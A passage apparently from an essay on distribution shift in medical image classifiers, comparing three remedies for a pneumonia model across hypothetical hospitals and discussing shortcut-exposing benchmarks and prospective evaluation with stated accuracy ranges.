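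A hospital also needs to diagnose the shift before choosing a remedy, because the right remedy at one site can do harm at another. The table gives the accuracy of three options at the new hospital, at the clinic where the scanner has made opacity uninformative, and at a third site where both cues work as in training but only 10% of patients have pneumonia:

| Site | Keep the classifier | Correct for 10% prevalence | Use opacity alone |
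|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Clinic with the poor scanner | 95% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Site with less pneumonia | 95% | 96.7% | 80% |

Each option is best at one site. Using any one of them everywhere gives an average accuracy of at most 80%, while choosing correctly at each site gives 90.6%. Achieving much of this gain with few labels, at sites its designers had not seen, would show that a diagnostic method is useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023, calling for a language that describes distribution shifts. Explanations might help too. Orgad and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that used a model's internals to predict its errors on unfamiliar data. Such predictions could help a hospital decide when to refer a case to a doctor.

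Another goal is better benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions meant to identify tests that expose shortcuts. These conditions would be useful in practice if the top models on such tests were also the best at new hospitals more often than the top models on ordinary tests.

Researchers could evaluate systems prospectively, by fixing the model and stating its expected performance before it reaches a new site. The evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model used scores from daily practice, which avoids some of the flaws of testing on finished records. Developers could also publish a range for the accuracy they expect at each site. If they claim their ranges are right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy should fall within the range at about 16 of 20 new hospitals.
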